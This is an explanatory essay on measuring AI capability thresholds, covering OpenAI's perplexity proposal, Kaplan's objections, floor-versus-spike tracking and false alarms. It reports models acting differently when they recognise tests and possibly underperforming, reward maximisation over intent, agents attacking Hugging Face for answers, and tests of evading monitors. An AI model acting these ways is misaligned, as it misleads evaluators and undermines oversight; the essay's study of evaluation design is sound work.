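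$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

$L$ is the log-perplexity, also called loss. Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 0.223, 1.386 and 0.916. Their average, $L$, is 0.805, so the perplexity is $e^{0.805}$, or about 2.24. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

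The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* report the values at which OpenAI saw new abilities. The last column gives the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI saw | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 37% |
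| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematics problems | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Not yet known | 50–51% |

Small improvements in prediction evidently accompany large changes in what models can do. But nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity values, so evaluators can't use perplexity to predict that an AI is about to become good at hacking. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities in the last range, doesn't know what they will be, and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This uncertainty is the best argument for a general threshold, which can require caution before anyone has identified the danger.

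The measure is less general than it sounds, because OpenAI calculated these figures on held-out data from its own code. It is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose the negative log probabilities of a model's predictions for a passage add up to 8. If its developer divides the passage into ten tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.8. With eight longer tokens it is 1.0, though the model has predicted the text equally well. Dividing this sum by the length of the text in bytes solves the problem, but companies would still need to agree on which text to use.

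Microsoft avoided both difficulties by using OpenAI's data and dividing the text in the same way. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

Pachocki suggested that developers stay below the first limit until they have, for example, a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman's later statement didn't add a number either.

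### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit.

The first is that loss measures only the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

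| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Mowshowitz similarly points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

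Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measure. They could presumably raise the measured loss by leaving text similar to the test data out of the first stage of training, then teach the model the same skills later.

The third is that a limit on loss would push developers toward smaller initial models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially less safe. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from IT之家, gives some supporting figures. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fell as models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that larger models are also better at detecting when they are being tested, which makes the lower scores hard to interpret.

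This shift is also worrying because reinforcement learning on easily checked tasks may make models more uneven, as Morris and colleagues suspect. If it does, a loss limit would restrain general ability while developers kept raising particular skills, such as hacking, well above that general level.

A limit on the first stage of training could at most halve the pace of progress, if the leading companies' models follow the same pattern as models that anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The effect might be smaller, since companies that could no longer improve the first stage would put more effort into the others.

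These are good objections to using perplexity alone, but OpenAI didn't propose that. Altman and Brockman want it "alongside other evaluations", and Pachocki acknowledged that it doesn't capture advances outside initial training, according to Mint's *Explained*. Kaplan also accepts part of OpenAI's concern about monitoring, since models with stronger initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down.

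Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI accelerates AI research. He also wants independent auditors inside the companies. The capability score improves on loss because it reflects the finished model, but it combines several abilities and can still conceal a sudden jump in one. The evasion tests and the research measure are thresholds for specific domains, so they would catch some of these jumps.

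### Watching the floor and the spikes

Morris and colleagues propose tracking a model's general floor as well as its spikes. A spike in a dangerous domain is a warning of harm that people could do with the model or that it could cause by accident. Complicated plans need several abilities at once, so a rising floor is a sign that the model may soon be able to carry them out.

The floor deserves separate attention. Suppose the uneven AI from the start of this section improves to the 50th percentile in both memory and vision. Its floor rises from 10 to 50, which could bring long projects within its reach. But neither company would notice anything new, because the AI's average rises only to 77.8, still short of the general threshold of 80, and its coding score doesn't change.

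The two warnings call for different responses. A company that sees a spike in biology can protect the model from theft and restrict who uses it for biology. If the floor rises, it makes more sense to limit the model's permissions and monitor it more closely when it works alone.

Morris and colleagues also expect a higher floor to make new dangerous spikes more likely, because specialized skills build on general competence. This is plausible, but they offer no data for it, and recent experience suggests that the floor is an unreliable predictor of such spikes. AI became superhuman at mathematics while its visual perception remained poor. A low floor therefore does not justify testing the dangerous domains less often.

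A higher floor can also make a model safer in some ways. Better judgment might have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face for answers they already had. An evaluator should record which ability raised the floor, because better memory makes long plans easier, while a better understanding of what the model is permitted to do might prevent accidents.

### Missed crossings and false alarms

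A threshold can fail because the tests are too weak to detect that a model has crossed it. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported an earlier assessment of the risks from automated research. The company had relied on a staff survey whose problems included its sample size and the framing of its questions. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it.

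Tests that models have nearly mastered create a similar problem. *wunan's shortform* quotes a forum comment complaining that one model scored close to the maximum on all of Anthropic's AI research tests, so the tests could hardly rule out a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic has since acknowledged in its stock market filings that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterward.

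Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which can bias results in either direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to detect. They obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. That study measured conduct rather than ability, but a model that knew the purpose of a hacking test might also perform below its ability.

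An average can hide a crossed threshold even when every test is accurate. If a general score is the average of 20 tests and only the hacking score changes, from 40 to 90, the average rises by just 2.5 points. A company that published only the average might mistake this for ordinary progress.

New tools can take a system past a threshold without changing the model. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserved its reasoning. A company would miss such a gain if it measured only perplexity or tested the system only once, before release. For an uneven system, the most important additions to test are those that compensate for its known weaknesses, such as a memory system or a second model that checks its work.

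A company can also declare too early that a threshold has been crossed. METR (2026) warned in July that an AI may do well on textbook research problems without being able to improve the highly optimized methods that leading companies use. It also urged caution about surveys in which staff reported that AI made them two to four times as productive. A company that acted on such evidence alone might delay a useful model for no benefit, and people would take its next warning less seriously.

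Using more domain thresholds makes false alarms more common. If each of six independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model has a 26% chance of setting off at least one. The company could respond to each alarm with a second, harder test, such as one of Karnofsky's limit evals, before taking any costly step. If the second test had the same false-alarm rate and independent errors, the chance of a confirmed false alarm would fall to about 1.5%. But if each test detects a real danger 90% of the time, requiring both would lower the chance of detecting it to 81%. When the potential harm is very large, it may be better to add temporary safeguards after the first alarm and use the second test to decide whether to remove them.
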